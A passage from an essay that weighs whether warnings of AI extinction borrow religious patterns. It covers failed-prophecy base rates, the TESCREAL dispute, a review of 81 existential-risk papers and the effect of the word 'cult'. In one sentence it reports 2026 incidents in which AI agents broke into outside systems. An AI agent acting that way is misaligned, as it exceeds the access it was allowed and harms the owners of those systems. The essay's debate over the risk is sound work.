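Moynihan places the argument from origin in a longer history. In 1949 the German philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the modern belief in progress was disguised Christian hope for the end of time, and therefore illegitimate. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that progress was a new idea, which developed as the world repeatedly failed to end and people slowly came to see history as something they made themselves. But in his view, Christianity had also taught Europeans to expect an answer to every question, including what history is for, and they went on to expect that answer from the idea of progress, which could not provide it.

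Moynihan thinks a reasonable fear of extinction by AI may be attracting religious expectations in a similar way. On this view, a critic should try to remove the religious additions and see how much of the warning is left.

Some warnings about AI may resemble religious ideas without being inherited from them. Anyone who thinks hard about an agent far more powerful than people will soon want to distinguish its abilities from its intentions, whether or not they have studied theology. Moynihan, by contrast, treats this likeness as an echo of religion. He describes medieval theologians, among them William of Ockham, who separated what God could do from what God chooses to do, and compares this with the distinction between unaligned and aligned superintelligence.

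### Which failed predictions count?

An argument from track record is stronger, because past errors are evidence about future ones. But it is hard to decide which past predictions resemble a warning about AI. The critics' own essays contain two possible comparison classes. Thelot cites a list of more than 200 predictions of the end of the world. The undergraduate essayist cites a review of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000. All 17 correctly predicted warming, and 10 matched the rate that scientists later observed.

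A simple rule for turning such a record into a forecast is Laplace's rule of succession:

chance that the next prediction is correct = (correct predictions + 1) ÷ (all predictions + 2)

The added numbers prevent the rule from treating something that has never happened as impossible.

| Comparison class | Predictions | Correct | Chance for the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions of the end of the world | 200 | 0 | 1 ÷ 202, or about 0.5% |
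| Climate models | 17 | 10 | 11 ÷ 19, or about 58% |

The second figure is more than 100 times the first, and neither is the chance that AI will kill everyone. A sceptic might put a 90% chance on the prophets being the right comparison and a 10% chance on the climate models. Her forecast would then be 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 58%, or about 6%. Almost all of that comes from the climate models, which she thinks are probably the wrong comparison. Other weights could give any forecast between 0.5% and 58%, and she can't choose the weights by counting failed predictions. She has to look at how people arrived at their predictions, which means examining the argument about AI itself.

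The essayist groups AI warnings with prophecy because climate scientists rely on a measured relationship between greenhouse gases and temperature, whereas evangelicals and people who fear AI both expect a sudden break with everything that came before. The criticism is fair, since nobody has a tested model of an AI takeover. But while climate models have a good record of predicting temperatures, nobody has tested a prediction that warming will end civilisation either. Researchers can also test parts of the AI warning in advance, for example by checking whether AI agents stay within the limits people set for them.

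The essayist also criticizes AI researchers for their record. In 1973 a British report by James Lighthill found that most workers in the field were disappointed with what 25 years of research had achieved. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1981 and received $850 million, ended in 1992 "with a whimper". These were failed promises about what machines would soon be able to do, so they count against confident timetables of any kind. They are little evidence of what a very capable machine would do once built. Many of the abilities researchers promised in the 1960s have also since arrived, decades late.

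As the essayist points out, nobody can look back on a correct prediction of human extinction, so a list of past extinction predictions would contain only failures even if the danger had been great. This doesn't apply to most of the 200 prophets, because believers expected to see the Messiah or the Last Judgment for themselves.

The other problem with the argument from track record is that many warnings about AI are conditional. In the Bible, Jonah announces that Nineveh will be destroyed, its people repent, and God spares the city. Jonah's prophecy could be listed as a failure even though the warning worked. However, conditional warnings are hard to disprove, because a person who makes one can always say that nobody has built the dangerous system yet. The argument is therefore most damaging to people who named a date or a level of capability that has already passed without disaster.

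### Belief as comfort

Russell Johnson, of the University of Chicago Divinity School, explains in Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying* how the prospect of extinction might comfort people. Some Christians find talk of the end times reassuring because it reminds them of God's power and they see themselves as being on God's side. Similarly, somebody who expects a godlike machine may enjoy being among the few who understand it and might still control it.

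Belonging to a community could also affect what people believe about AI. Torres grew up as an evangelical Christian, lost that faith and then took up transhumanism, which they say filled "a religion-shaped hole". Ozy Brennan, a writer in the San Francisco Bay Area's rationalist community, has often been to parties where about half the guests thought the other half were driving humanity extinct. Someone whose friends all talk this way would find it awkward to change their mind.

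These are plausible accounts of how some people might come to believe in AI catastrophe, but they are anecdotes and one scholar's interpretation. To make a psychological argument, these critics would need evidence that lonely people, or people who have lost their religion, are more likely to accept the warning than others who have heard the same case for it. None of them offers any, and Torres's own story is about a movement based on hope rather than fear.

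Even good evidence of this kind would only affect how far to trust people, without refuting what they say. That matters when a listener has to rely on someone else's judgment, but much less when she can check the argument herself. Ord's case depends partly on a survey of when AI researchers expected machines to outperform human workers, and if those researchers were seeking comfort, their estimates would deserve less weight.

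Self-interested motives are also easy to find on every side of the debate. Johnson cites the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who argue that some signatories of public warnings exaggerate the danger to make their own products look powerful. An investor in AI has an equally obvious motive for believing that it is safe.

### If warnings are religious, so are promises

Geraci's main examples are promises, not warnings. Kurzweil called his work a "spiritual quest", and he and Moravec expected people to live forever as software and to bring back the dead as detailed simulations. Their ideas had influence. Kurzweil spoke to Congress in favour of nanotechnology research before it doubled its spending on the field, and Google helped fund the university he co-founded to prepare leaders for the singularity. Geraci lists Bill Joy, who gave the Pandora's box warning, among the critics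 of these beliefs.

Anyone who rejects warnings about AI because they sound religious should therefore be just as suspicious of promises about it. Marc Andreessen describes people like Yudkowsky as an "apocalypse cult", but in a passage quoted in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, he says AI could help with everything "from curing all diseases to achieving interstellar travel". That forecast resembles Christian hopes, so the same objection would apply to it.

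Torres accepts this symmetry and considers the two camps closely related. In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres says the hostility between the camps can give the false impression that their views are far apart. Torres thinks both camps want to colonise space and replace humanity with something grander, and that they disagree mainly about timing and safety.

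Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, replies that people can share premises without sharing a creed. American Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections and free speech, and a medieval peasant might struggle to tell them apart, but nobody would say they want the same things. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan adds that atheists have long looked for meaning in improving the world, and that if working together to do so is enough to make a religion, there is nothing wrong with religion.

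Brennan thinks the real dispute is about facts, because whether people worry more about AI than about climate change depends on whether they think AI could kill everyone within 30 years, not on their views about the distant future. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, objects that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and leaves out much of the history of AI. Torres answers that a movement they consider dangerous and often racist is worth being upset about.

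Brennan is right that calling both camps religious doesn't show whether either forecast is correct. Both could be wrong if AI turns out to be an important but ordinary technology, and finding that out requires evidence about AI.

### A review of 81 papers

Some critics have looked for religious conviction in academic work. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026, *AI and Ethics*) searched two large databases in September 2024 for papers on existential risk from AI. They found 188 after removing duplicates and kept 81 that dealt with the subject at length. At least two of the three researchers read each one.

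The reviewers concluded that much of this literature makes bold claims with weak support. Many papers assume that AI will become conscious, or calculate the probability of disaster in ways that look more precise than they are. Almost none discuss the chips, money, electricity and politics that any future AI depends on. The reviewers described an "at times, quasi-messianic" conviction that machines will surpass people, and called for less dramatic language and more attention to how companies and governments use AI now.

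The most useful criticisms in the review don't depend on the comparison with messianic belief. In one of the 81 papers, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that improvements in AI will run into physical limits and resource shortages. If he is right, both the warnings and the promises are exaggerated. The point about consciousness affects some papers more than others, because the technical argument doesn't require a machine to feel anything.

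"Quasi-messianic" is the reviewers' interpretation of the papers' tone, and they don't report how many papers it fits. They acknowledge that their databases miss many publications, including most of the critical ones, and they cite an earlier review that found that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. They searched well before the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, so the papers could not have used those incidents as evidence.

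Bareis and colleagues also say that Andreessen and Peter Thiel helped move the "X-risk agenda" (existential risk) to the centre of American policy. But Andreessen calls people who promote that agenda a cult, and Thiel has compared them to the Antichrist. Brennan's complaint about lumping opponents together applies here too.

The worry that dramatic warnings draw attention away from present harms is partly about politics, which Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on ordinary readers did not cover. Bareis and colleagues note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction almost word for word in a 2023 speech. The speech shows that the language reached a powerful politician, but not that it led her to neglect anything else.

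### What "cult" and "doomer" do to a warning

Comparing a warning about AI to religion could damage its reception even if the comparison is a poor argument. In April 2026 a man threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about his fear of extinction by AI and cited Yudkowsky's influence. His parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. On the day of the attack, Andreessen wrote that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" bear responsibility for their followers' violence, and added a photograph of the murderous cult leader Charles Manson. Yudkowsky condemned the attack and said that "only law can prevent extinction". Such an attack is a serious reason to word warnings carefully, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

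No published experiment appears to have tested whether calling people a cult or "doomers" makes the public less likely to believe their warnings about AI. *some reasons to not say doomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the word recalls the dismissive "OK boomer" and that outsiders use it more than the people it describes. Torres reports that accelerationists use "doomer" and "decel" (short for "decelerationist") to denigrate people who urge caution. Both accounts are anecdotal, and they describe how people use the words, not how listeners respond.

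The evidence on "cult" is better, though none of it concerns AI. In *‘Cult’ rhetoric in the twenty-first century*, Thomas and Graham-Hyde (2024) report a 2021 survey with more than 2,000 responses. People tended to see "cult" and "brainwashing" as negative and were more likely to see "new religious movement" and "minority religion" as neutral. Thomas and Graham-Hyde cite two earlier studies with similar results. Paul Olson found in 2006 that people viewed "cult" more negatively than "new Christian church", and Jeffrey Pfeifer found in 1992 that calling a group a cult led people to assume that it brainwashed its members.

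If the same thing happens with AI, people who hear that a warning comes from a cult may assume that its supporters have stopped thinking for themselves, and so give their agreement less weight. This is a guess, because Pfeifer's participants were judging a group, and a person can distrust a group and still accept a claim she has also heard from Geoffrey Hinton or the Pope. Thomas and Graham-Hyde note that people now use "cult" for politics, health and much else, often as an insult for views they oppose, which may have made the word less damaging.

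Religious readers might respond differently from secular ones, for whom calling a belief religious usually implies that it is irrational. A devout Christian is unlikely to object to prophecy as such, but she may object strongly to a rival faith that offers eternal life through machines. For her, Torres's comparison could discredit the promises of AI more than the warnings.
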